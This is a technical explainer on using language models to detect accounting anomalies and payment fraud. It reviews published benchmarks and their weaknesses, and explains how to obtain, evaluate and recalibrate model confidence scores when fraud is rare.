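With a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 0.24%, even Mistral-8B would have a precision of only about 28% if anomalies were rarer, at 0.1% of entries. In a ledger of a million entries, it would find 960 of the 1,000 anomalies and raise about 2,400 false alarms. GPT-5-mini's precision would be about 1% at the same base rate. The estimate for Mistral-8B is rough because it is based on only 12 false positives, and the true precision could plausibly be below 20% or above 40%.

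### The private ledger

The second test used real, anonymised accounting data from an industry partner. The anonymisation had removed the IDs that link the lines of an entry, so the models classified each line separately. This time the prompt included the line and a list of warning signs, such as large round numbers. It also included statistics about the ledger, such as the median amount and the number of transactions by the same user, and a hint giving the Isolation Forest's classification and score for that line.

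Kadir and colleagues used the results of journal entry tests that the client had approved as labels. These tests flagged 329 of the 5,000 lines. They also removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. The table shows the anomalies found, followed by the false positives.

| Model | Full prompt | Without the forest's hint | Without the hint or the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 323, 740 | 259, 543 | 23, 290 |
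| Gemma-7B | 256, 32 | 311, 1,973 | 71, 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282, 1,369 | 267, 1,232 | 112, 1,668 |
| Mistral-8B | 295, 468 | not reported | not reported |
| Isolation Forest alone | 315, 719 | – | – |

For this ledger, the paper gives precision for anomalies only, so its two sets of results are not directly comparable. On the same measure, Mistral-8B's precision falls from 0.80 to 0.39, rather than from 0.90 as it first appears.

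Gemma-7B did best with the full prompt, with a precision of 89% and a recall of 78%. Without the forest's hint, its false positives rose from 32 to 1,973, and Kadir and colleagues conclude that the hint is crucial for precision. The four counts for the run without the hint add up to 5,300 instead of 5,000 and include 345 anomalies instead of 329, so either the model was tested on a different set of lines or the published counts contain an error. Removing the hint reduced false positives for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the claim depends on Gemma-7B's doubtful counts alone.

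With the full prompt, Gemma-2B found 323 anomalies and produced 740 false positives, almost the same as the forest's 315 and 719. This is what one would expect if the model mostly repeated the hint. The paper does not report how often the model and the forest agreed, which would settle whether it did.

The evidence that the statistics help is stronger. Without the hint or the statistics in the prompt, Gemma-2B found only 7% of the anomalies. Its precision was also 7%, about what random flagging would achieve when 6.6% of the lines are anomalies. Llama-3.1-8B's precision was also no better than chance. A single line does not show whether a €4,000 posting is routine or extraordinary for that company.

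### Labels made from rules

The test is circular because it treats the auditors' rules as the correct answers. Even a perfect model would only reproduce rules that the auditors can already run with almost no effort. The warning signs in the prompt also overlap with typical journal entry tests, such as those for unusual amounts and timing, which pushes the models towards the same answers as the rules.

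This kind of test also penalises the discoveries that would make a language model worth using. If a model flagged 40 fraudulent lines that no rule catches, all 40 would count as false positives. If it correctly passed a harmless late posting that a rule had flagged, its recall would fall. Gemma-7B's 32 false positives could be mistakes or the most useful flags in the experiment, and only an auditor who investigated them could tell which.

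Auditors can instead label entries by hand. Schreier, Gnoss and colleagues (2026) compared outlier detection methods on real data from three accounts that external auditors had labelled. Such labels are expensive and record an auditor's judgement rather than proven fraud, but with them evaluators can credit a method for finding something that the rules missed.

### Two approaches from 2024

Earlier researchers showed a language model many rows at once to establish what was normal. In *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took 150 rows at a time and gave the model one column of numbers per prompt, asking which values were abnormal. A row's score was the number of columns in which the model flagged its value.

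GPT-4 had an average ROC-AUC of 0.741 on a set of general benchmarks, none of them ledgers. ECOD, a simple statistical method that also examines each column separately, reached 0.755. Llama 2 was close to chance at 0.511, and sometimes matched values to the wrong row numbers, invented rows or listed every row as abnormal.

This method suits auditors because it needs no labels and no clean sample of normal entries, but it considers each column separately. It can therefore miss a €3,000 payment entered under a junior clerk's user ID if both values are common in the ledger and only the combination is suspicious. A high score means that several of a row's values are extreme, which a competent fraudster can easily avoid.

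The second approach used language models to turn entries into numbers. In *Advancing Anomaly Detection*, Bakumenko, Plant and colleagues (2024) wrote the source system, account and debit or credit sign of each line as text. They used small language models to convert each entry into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the embeddings to recognise eight types of error that auditors had created in real journal entries.

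The best combination found all 21 anomalies in the test set with 8 false alarms among 3,817 normal entries, a precision of 72%. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same eight types, so the method still needs labels. Its score measures how closely an entry resembles errors that auditors had thought of, and a new kind of fraud might not resemble any of them.

Bakumenko and colleagues measured success by recall averaged over both classes, which hides false alarms much as averaged precision does. One neural network scored 0.978 on this measure even though 169 of its 190 flags were wrong. Compared with a conventional encoding of the same fields, the embeddings helped logistic regression and neural networks but made random forests and support vector machines less accurate.

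### Scoring a row by its likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and this can be used to score rows for anomalies without asking the model to classify them. *AnoLLM* (Tsai, Teng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a small model to predict the contents of rows known to be normal. A new row then gets a high anomaly score if the model assigns it a low probability.

Their program writes each row as text, such as "user is Bob, account is 4930, amount is 0.3". The amount is the number of standard deviations from the mean, rounded to one decimal place. The program shuffles the fields during training, so the model learns to predict any field from any of the others. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the row:

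score = −[log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …]

The program averages this score over 21 orders of the fields. Suppose that, in one order, the model gives the user a probability of 0.5, the account 0.2 given the user, and the amount 0.1 given both. Their product is 0.01, so the score is 4.6. If this user almost never posts to this account, the second probability might be 0.001, which raises the score to 9.9. The method can therefore detect an odd combination of two common values. For free text such as a memo, the program divides by the number of tokens, because otherwise every long memo would look suspicious.

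A high score means the row is improbable given the rows used for training. A legitimate entry, such as an annual insurance premium, may also be improbable. If the training data contain a year of false invoices that nobody noticed, the model will give similar invoices low scores. This is a serious problem for auditors, who cannot be sure that any part of a ledger is clean. In the experiments, the researchers used the labels to remove all known anomalies from the training data.

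Tsai and colleagues tested AnoLLM on three datasets involving fraud, among others, but not on ledgers. On a mix of real and fake job advertisements with long text fields, AnoLLM had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.81, while the best of twelve other methods reached 0.76. This is an encouraging sign for ledgers with informative memos. On vehicle insurance claims, AnoLLM's ROC-AUC was at most 0.57, and its PR-AUC was 0.14, compared with about 0.11 for a random ranking.

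On the e-commerce fraud dataset, AnoLLM had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1, as did seven of the other methods. A later study that reran AnoLLM on this dataset got only 0.60. The difference may be due to the fields used, since Tsai and colleagues had calculated the time between a customer's sign-up and purchase, which could separate the frauds almost by itself.

Training on text seems to help little when the fields are mostly numbers. Across 30 such datasets, AnoLLM's average ROC-AUC was 0.884, compared with 0.867 for an identical network that had never been trained on text.

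### Having the model write the scoring program

*LLM as Detector* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which reran AnoLLM, also proposes a less resource-intensive method, LLM-Detector. In this method, a language model writes a scoring program, as in SAGE for labelled payments, but without seeing any examples of fraud.

A conventional program first summarises a sample of normal rows. It calculates the mean, variance and range of each numerical field and the frequency of each category. It then estimates which fields depend on which others, and selects up to 100 representative rows. Gemini 3.0 receives these summaries and writes code that gives any new row a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

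score = outlier penalty + dependency penalty + density penalty

The outlier penalty grows as individual values become rarer or more extreme. The dependency penalty applies when a field has an abnormal value but the fields it depends on are normal, as with an unusually high tax bill on an ordinary purchase. The density penalty measures how far the numerical fields, taken together, lie from those of the representative rows.

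The language model is not needed once the code exists, so scoring a large ledger costs very little. However, the representative rows are real entries, so a company using an outside model would send it up to 100 of them.

The table gives the ROC-AUC on the three datasets closest to finance. All the figures come from Nguyen and colleagues, and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | LLM-Detector | AnoLLM | Isolation Forest |
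|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce fraud | 0.710 | 0.604 | 0.480 |
| Vehicle insurance fraud | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Bank | 0.645 | 0.648 | 0.512 |

LLM-Detector was clearly better on e-commerce fraud but close to chance on insurance fraud. The "Bank" dataset probably contains no fraud. Its size and class counts match a well-known dataset of marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, in which the rarer class is customers who agreed to open a deposit account. These customers count as anomalies only because they are in the minority.

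LLM-Detector averaged 0.741 across twelve datasets from various fields, compared with 0.697 for AnoLLM. Much of that lead depends on which model writes the code, since LLM-Detector's average fell to 0.722 with GPT-5.2 and 0.707 with DeepSeek V3.2.

The design can also miss a kind of anomaly that matters for ledgers. As the paper describes it, the dependency penalty requires a value that is abnormal by itself, and the density penalty covers only numerical fields, so neither applies when a common user posts to a common account that they have never used. Gronewald and colleagues planted roughly this kind of anomaly in their synthetic ledger, and AnoLLM's likelihood could in principle detect it.

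Nguyen and colleagues call the score calibrated, meaning that it stays within fixed limits and is comparable between rows. The program contains no information about how often unusual rows turn out to be fraudulent. An entry that scores 80 has collected 80 penalty points for being unusual, but its chance of being fraudulent could be 80%, 1% or any other value.

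## Getting a confidence score from a language model

A yes-or-no answer about whether a payment is fraudulent fixes a single trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms. If a model answers "yes" for 10,890 payments, as in the running example, a team that can review only 2,000 of them cannot tell from these answers which are the most suspicious. The bank also cannot set different thresholds for different payment amounts. Ranking payments and varying the threshold both require a score that rises with the chance of fraud.

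### Four ways to get a score

| Method | What the model returns | Queries per payment | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | a number in the answer | 1 | any model |
| Token probabilities | the probability of each possible answer | 1 | a model that exposes them |
| Risk scale | a grade, such as 1 to 5 | 1 | any model |
| Repeated or rephrased queries | several answers to combine | 2 to 10 in the studies below | any model, plus labelled records for some ways of combining |

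The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer usually refers to its own verdict, so a program has to convert it into a probability of fraud. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, give the rule for a stated confidence c:

P(fraud) = c if the verdict is "yes", and 1 − c if it is "no"

A "no" at 95% confidence becomes a 5% probability of fraud, and a "yes" at 55% stays at 55%. A bank that sorted payments by raw confidence, without this conversion, would put the model's surest "no" answers at the top of the review queue. Sun and colleagues think language models' reputation for unreliable confidence comes partly from confusing these two numbers.

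Confidence scores in whole percentages are too coarse for rare events. A "no" at 95% converts to a 5% chance of fraud, which is above the running example's 2% threshold, so the payment is flagged. A payment passes only if the model answers "no" at 99% or 100%. A typical payment has a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, which would require a "no" at 99.9%, a value the scale doesn't have. The prompt can instead ask for the probability of the outcome directly, as *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does for credit risk. This makes the conversion unnecessary, but whole percentages are still too coarse near zero.

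Token probabilities avoid the need for a stated number. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a yes or no, a program can read the probabilities of the two answers and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

P(fraud) = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.06, "no" has 0.90 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.04, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or 6.25%.

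A program may have access to the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), a system for classifying moral values in text, checks the top 20 and gives the chosen label a probability of 100% if the opposite label is not among them. In fraud detection, this rule would give a score of zero to every payment for which "yes" was missing from the list, so the bank could not rank those payments. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities at all, and only two of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested did. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can always read them.

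These probabilities can also refine a coarse risk scale. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a study that rates companies' climate disclosures, averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model grades two payments 2 out of 5, each with 70% probability. If the remaining 30% is on grade 3 for one payment and grade 1 for the other, their averages are 2.3 and 1.7, so the bank can tell them apart.

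### Five grades or a yes/no answer

Tan and colleagues tested whether a risk scale improves fraud detection. They gave three models the same payments and retrieved examples, and asked for either the usual grade from 1 to 5 or a yes-or-no answer. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as a flag. The table gives the MCC for the scale first, then for yes/no.

| Dataset | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
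| CCF | 0.36, 0.51 | 0.80, 0.37 | 0.32, 0.18 |
| CCFRAUD | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.37 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.57, 0.36 | 0.59, 0.40 |
| PaySim | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.72, 0.34 | 0.28, 0.26 |

The scale did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, and yes/no did better in the other two, both with Qwen3-14B. Yes/no led by only 0.01 on CCFRAUD. Its lead on CCF was much larger, but that test set has only 14 frauds, and about 23 fewer false alarms among 8,000 payments would be enough to produce that lead.

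Tan and colleagues suggest that the scale lets a model express uncertainty about ambiguous payments instead of forcing a decision. The two formats may also differ in where they set the cut-off. If Gemma 3-12B tends to answer "yes" for payments that it would grade 3, lowering the scale's cut-off to 3 would produce much the same flags and MCC as the yes/no format. Results at every cut-off would show whether the grades rank payments better or whether 4 happened to be a good cut-off. Either way, a five-point scale gives a bank four cut-offs to choose from instead of one.

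### How many thresholds a score offers

A score can rank payments well and still be hard to use if many payments share the same value. Sun and colleagues measured this problem with nine models on three text datasets. The models answered yes/no questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, and answered biomedical questions. Two of the 27 combinations of model and dataset failed because the answers were often unreadable, which left 25.

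After conversion, stated confidence ranked the cases well. Because positives were so common, a random ranking would already have a high PR-AUC, so the researchers rescaled it using the share of positives, b:

normalised PR-AUC = (PR-AUC − b) / (1 − b)

The result is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, and the average across the 25 combinations was 0.80. But stated confidence had only 1 to 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the cases shared the most common level. Fraud probabilities of 5% and 95% count as one level here because both express 95% confidence in a verdict. A bank that sets a threshold on the probability of fraud would separate them, so it could have up to twice as many levels.

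Now suppose that the highest level holds 3% of the payments in the running example. The strictest usable threshold produces 30,000 flags, and any higher one produces none, so no threshold suits a team that can review only 2,000 payments. If the 30,000 include 900 of the frauds, a random 2,000 of them would contain about 60. Reviewing all the flags would cost $300,000 and prevent $450,000 of losses, which would be worthwhile, but the bank wouldn't have the staff to do it.

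Recalibration can't break these ties, because it gives payments with the same score the same new value. The team could use other information instead, for example by reviewing the largest tied payments first or sorting the tied payments by a tabular model's score, although the tabular model would then be doing the fine ranking.

It is unclear how far these results apply to fraud. Positives made up 62% to 66% of the three datasets, and Sun and colleagues list severe imbalance among the conditions they did not test. When only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, most scores should be close to zero, and the number of distinct scores above them could be larger or smaller than in these datasets. GPT-6-Astra gave 266 distinct scores in the Visa test, which is some reason for optimism. However, the bank mainly needs to know how many payments share the highest scores, and Dou and colleagues do not report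 this.

Models use few of the available values even on a wide scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in answers to knowledge and mathematics questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values from 0 to 100, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were correct.

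In the same experiments, confidence scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and a scale from 0 to 5 was worse than both. A bank should be careful about copying the 0-to-20 scale, because its smallest step above zero stands for 5%, and a model that used it literally would give almost every payment a 0.

Asking the model for more decimal places does not help either. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals, PR-AUC fell in all six combinations they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580, which is worse than a random ranking.

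### Asking more than once

Querying a model several times about the same case can provide information that a single answer lacks. Sun and colleagues tried this in two ways, either rephrasing the original question ten times or asking ten narrower questions. A logistic regression trained on labelled cases then combined the ten answers into one score.

Narrower questions raised the median number of confidence levels from 6 to 228 and cut the share of cases at the most common level from 58% to 3%. The ranking often did not improve, however. Rephrased questions beat a single stated confidence on PR-AUC in 9 of the 25 combinations, and narrower questions did so in only 4. Weaker models gained the most. For example, rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's PR-AUC on the sentence pairs from 0.80 to 0.95. On the questions about passages, narrower questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini's PR-AUC from 0.98 to 0.77.

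Averaging the ten answers would require no labelled cases, but it works badly if a "yes" is evidence of fraud for some questions and evidence against it for others. "Is the amount unusual for this customer?" and "Has the customer paid this shop before?" could both get a "yes", but only the first "yes" would suggest fraud. On the sentence pairs, averaging the answers to the narrower questions gave a PR-AUC of 0.46, compared with 0.91 for the regression.

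Agreement between answers to the same question is another signal that requires no labels. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined it with stated confidence:

score = ½ × share of answers that agree with the majority + ½ × average confidence stated in those answers

In tests of three open-weight models that write out long reasoning before answering, the confidence stated in a single attempt separated right from wrong answers to science and engineering questions with a ROC-AUC of 0.738. Averaging stated confidence over eight attempts raised this to 0.783, and agreement among eight attempts gave 0.755. A score combining stated confidence and agreement reached 0.802 with only two attempts. Two attempts with both signals would therefore be a sensible first trial for a bank considering repeated queries.

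A program can also estimate confidence by giving a model the same data in several formats and measuring how often its answers agree. Voss (2026) tested this with tables in four file formats in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*. For GPT-4o, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.52 with stated confidence to 0.78 with format agreement, although the four-format test covered only 500 of the 2,000 questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated confidence was already informative, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.78. A bank could apply this method to a payment by writing its fields as a sentence, a list and a table row.

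However, agreement is a poor measure of small probabilities. With ten queries, the share of "yes" answers can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. Steps of 2 points require 50 queries per payment, or 50 million in the running example. A model may also make the same mistake every time. If it always classifies a $12 purchase with a Gmail address as harmless, every answer will be "no" even when the purchase is fraudulent.

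Extra queries also take time. In Tan and colleagues' tests with retrieved examples, GPT-OSS-20B took about 2 seconds to answer for one IEEE-CIS payment, and Qwen3-14B took almost 11. Ten queries in a row would take about 20 seconds with GPT-OSS-20B and nearly two minutes with Qwen3-14B. A bank could run them in parallel, but it would then need ten times the computing capacity.

### Does high confidence mean a correct answer?

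A language model's stated confidence often does not match its accuracy. Voss asked five models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% but answered only 76.2% of the questions correctly, and its confidence was barely useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 88.9% and an accuracy of 65.5%, but it tended to state lower confidence when it was wrong.

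On a second, harder set of questions, stated confidence had a ROC-AUC between 0.68 and 0.76 for all five models, so Voss's conclusion that it doesn't work for questions about tables is too strong. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

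Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last, at 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models in the test.

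The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. No perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's result proves miscalibration, but a score between 0.1875 and 0.25 would not. The paper also states that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same score to three decimals.

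Small models seem especially prone to overconfidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three small reasoning models. On mathematics problems, these models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

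One remedy is to train the model with a reward that depends on its confidence. With c for the stated confidence and z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a typical reward is:

reward = z − (c − z)²

A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but it did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They explain that the training can only reinforce confidence values the model already produces, so a model that almost never outputs 20% has almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right.

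They therefore fine-tuned the model first on a wide range of confidence values. The target for each answer was the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which was 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. For a problem the model solves 40% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. With this extra stage, the average ROC-AUC on mathematics tests rose from 0.82 to 0.86. A bank that fine-tunes its own model could try the same approach, but the researchers did not test it on rare outcomes.

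Estimating whether an answer is correct is also a different problem from estimating whether a payment is fraudulent. A model that answered "no" with 99% confidence for every payment in the running example would be right 99.9% of the time, so it would be slightly underconfident, but its scores would be useless because they would all be the same. A fraud team needs the model's confidence in "no" to be lower for fraudulent payments than for legitimate ones.

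*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 31 tabular datasets without labelled examples. The models' risk scores were poorly calibrated, but predictions near 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate than those in the middle, so on many of the tasks the scores could help decide which cases to leave to a person.

### Token probabilities or stated numbers

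Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compared token probabilities with the numbers models stated when asked, using American census records. Their software, folktexts, turns each record into a short description of a person and asks about an outcome, such as whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They tested 17 models, mostly in pairs of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

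They measured calibration error by sorting the scores into ten ranges and averaging the gap between the scores and the actual share of high earners in each range. They concluded that instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities and improved that of stated numbers. Tuned models' token probabilities moved towards 0 and 1 even when the description left the answer uncertain. The income results support the first conclusion better than the second, because tuning increased the calibration error of token probabilities in six of eight pairs but reduced that of stated numbers in only four.

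Among the tuned models, stated numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities in eight of nine cases. GPT-4o mini's calibration error was 0.24 with token probabilities and 0.05 with stated numbers. However, its ROC-AUC was slightly lower with stated numbers (0.83 instead of 0.85), and most of the other models had a similarly small drop.

Stated probabilities may perform even worse relative to token probabilities when outcomes are rare. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of risk prediction from medical records, cites a 2024 comparison of six open-weight models on five medical datasets. In that comparison, stated probabilities ranked patients less well than token probabilities did, and the gap was larger for small models and imbalanced data.

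Sun and colleagues also found that token probabilities ranked cases better than stated confidence for the two models that exposed them, though PR-AUC rose by only 0.003 to 0.050. Token probabilities gave 24 to 91 levels, far more than stated confidence, but 65% to 94% of cases had a confidence above 99%. Much of the useful variation in fraud detection may lie within that narrow band, so a program should store the probabilities at full precision instead of rounding them to whole percentages. A bank with labelled payments can correct poor calibration later, but this won't restore ranking information missing from the score. Token probabilities are therefore the better score to try first if the bank can access them.

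## Turning the score into a probability

In the running example, a payment is worth flagging when its chance of being fraudulent is above 2%. A language model's score can rank payments well without being an accurate estimate of that chance. Among payments with a score of 0.06, the true fraud rate might be 6% or 0.1%, and the bank should review them only in the first case. The bank therefore has to compare scores with outcomes and correct the scores that don't match the observed fraud rates.

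### How to build a reliability diagram

A score s is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes:

P(fraud | s = p) = p

Many scores occur too rarely to check individually, so analysts sort the payments into score ranges and compare the average score in each range with its observed fraud rate. The table shows this comparison for an invented model and the million payments of the running example.

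| Score range | Payments | Average score | Frauds expected | Frauds found | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 900,000 | 0.02% | 180 | 180 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% to 2% | 85,000 | 0.3% | 255 | 255 | 0.3% |
| 2% to 5% | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Above 5% | 5,000 | 8.9% | 445 | 445 | 8.9% |

A reliability diagram plots each range as a point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the fraud rate on the vertical axis. If a range is calibrated, its point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for the 2% to 5% range lies below the diagonal because its average score is two and a half times its fraud rate. On linear axes from 0% to 100%, all four points would be bunched in the bottom left corner, so a fraud team should use logarithmic axes.

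### Three measures and what they miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and fraud rate, weighted by the number of payments in each range:

ECE = sum over ranges of (share of payments in the range) × |fraud rate − average score|

In the table, only the 2% to 5% range adds to the ECE. It holds 1% of the payments and has a gap of 1.8 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.00018, which looks almost perfect. But reviewing those 10,000 payments costs $100,000 and prevents only $60,000 of fraud.

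A model that gives every payment a score of 0.1% does even better, with an ECE of zero, because exactly 0.1% of the payments are fraudulent. However, it flags nothing at the 2% threshold and cannot rank any payment above another.

The usual choice of ten equally wide ranges hides more errors. The first range runs from 0% to 10%, so it contains the 2% threshold and almost all the payments. Within it, scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. *TCE* (2023) proposes a measure based on statistical tests. In its experiments on a severely imbalanced dataset of web pages, several models had a small ECE, but the test-based measure indicated that none was well calibrated.

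Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) on five public datasets. The lowest value for ordinary training, 0.008, came from the dataset with the rarest positive class, which made up 1.4% of records. Scoring every record zero on that dataset would have given an ECE of only 0.014. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), ECE also falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, so values from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

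Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards a model for telling frauds from legitimate payments. In its formula, p is now the predicted probability of fraud, and y is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. Its values look tiny when fraud is rare, so it needs a reference point. Always predicting the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.000999 in the running example. A bank can report the improvement over that constant forecast:

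improvement = 1 − Brier score / [b(1 − b)]

If every payment in the table has the average score for its range, the Brier score is 0.000961 and the improvement is 3.8%. Correcting the faulty range would save the bank $40,000 but raise the improvement only to 4.1%.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

log loss = −average of [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The constant forecast has a log loss of 0.0079, and the log loss of the model in the table is 28% lower. Log loss gives more weight than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities, such as 0.02% and 0.3%. But a single fraud with a score of zero makes the log loss infinite, so programs usually replace zeros with a very small number, and that number can largely determine the result.

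Whichever of these averages it uses, the bank should also compare the expected number of frauds with the number found among payments scored just above and just below the 2% threshold. If the scores were accurate, the 10,000 payments in the faulty range would include 300 frauds, give or take about 35 by chance, so finding 120 is clear evidence that the scores are too high.

### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

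Three common methods fit a function that converts the model's score, s, into a better calibrated one. They need labelled records that the model did not train on. The first two are easiest to write with log odds, L = ln[s / (1 − s)].

| Method | Corrected score | What the program estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | log odds become L / T | one number, T |
| Platt scaling | log odds become a × L + b | two numbers, a and b |
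| Isotonic regression | a staircase that never goes down | the height and position of every step |

A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards 0% and 100%. A score of 50% never changes, so no temperature can lower every score. This is a serious limitation for fraud, where all of a language model's scores are often too high. Suppose payments with a score of 30% have a true fraud rate of 0.1%. A temperature of 0.12 would correct them, but it would also raise a score of 60% to about 96%.

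Platt scaling can lower all the scores at once through the intercept, b (not to be confused with the base rate). The original version applies a and b to the raw score instead of its log odds, which makes it less suitable for rare events, for a reason explained below.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the fraud rate observed at that score, and merges neighboring groups wherever the rate falls as the score rises. Suppose the scores 1%, 2% and 3% each belong to 1,000 payments, with 5, 30 and 20 frauds respectively. The 3% group has fewer frauds than the 2% group, so the method merges them into one group with 50 frauds in 2,000 payments. The corrected scores are 0.5%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The method can fit any rising curve, but it gives the same probability to some payments that had different scores. Like the other two methods, it cannot separate payments that had the same score.

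The number of frauds in the calibration data matters more than the number of records. At the running example's base rate, 10,000 payments contain about ten frauds and 100,000 contain about 100. With 100 frauds, a bank can estimate the overall fraud rate to within about 20%, which may be enough for Platt scaling. If isotonic regression spreads those frauds over ten steps, each step has only about ten, and its estimated rate could easily be wrong by half. To reduce computation, a bank can keep all its frauds and a tenth of its legitimate payments, if it counts each of those legitimate payments ten times.

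Liu compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on models trained with SMOTE, a method that balances the training data by creating synthetic rare-class records between real ones. On German credit records, the only financial dataset of the five tested, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.100 to 0.026, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.043. About 30% of those records belonged to the rarer class, so the result is weak evidence about payments, where fraud is much rarer.

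Liu reports that Platt scaling lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.002, but this figure compares the corrected SMOTE model with a model trained without SMOTE. Platt scaling lowered the SMOTE model's average ROC-AUC from 0.867 to 0.848, partly because the correction needed 30% of the training data.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Scores that are calibrated on one set of payments become wrong on another with a different base rate. Researchers call this prevalence shift, and the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

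odds of fraud given the record = odds of fraud overall × [P(record | fraud) / P(record | legitimate)]

The last factor is the evidence from the record itself. If it is the same in both settings, only the overall odds change. Let b be the base rate in the calibration data and b′ the base rate in use. Dividing out the old overall odds and multiplying by the new ones gives:

corrected odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

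A score of 0.90 calibrated on data that is half fraud corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, where the overall odds of fraud are 1 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the overall odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.89%. This is below the 2% threshold, so the bank should let the payment through.

| Score on half-fraud data | Probability at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% |
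| 90% | 0.89% |
| 95% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

The 2% threshold corresponds to a score of 95.3% on the balanced data. A model that outputs its confidence in whole percentages can give only five scores above that, and a score of 100% stays at 100% whatever the base rate.

The same formula corrects for undersampling, which means removing many legitimate records before training. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analysed how this biases a model's probabilities. If the bank keeps all its frauds and a share k of its legitimate records, the odds of fraud in the training data are 1/k times the odds in its full records, so multiplying the model's odds by k corrects them. If the bank keeps a tenth of its legitimate records, a score of 30% becomes 4.1%. The bank can instead leave the scores unchanged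 and raise the threshold from 2% to 16.9%.

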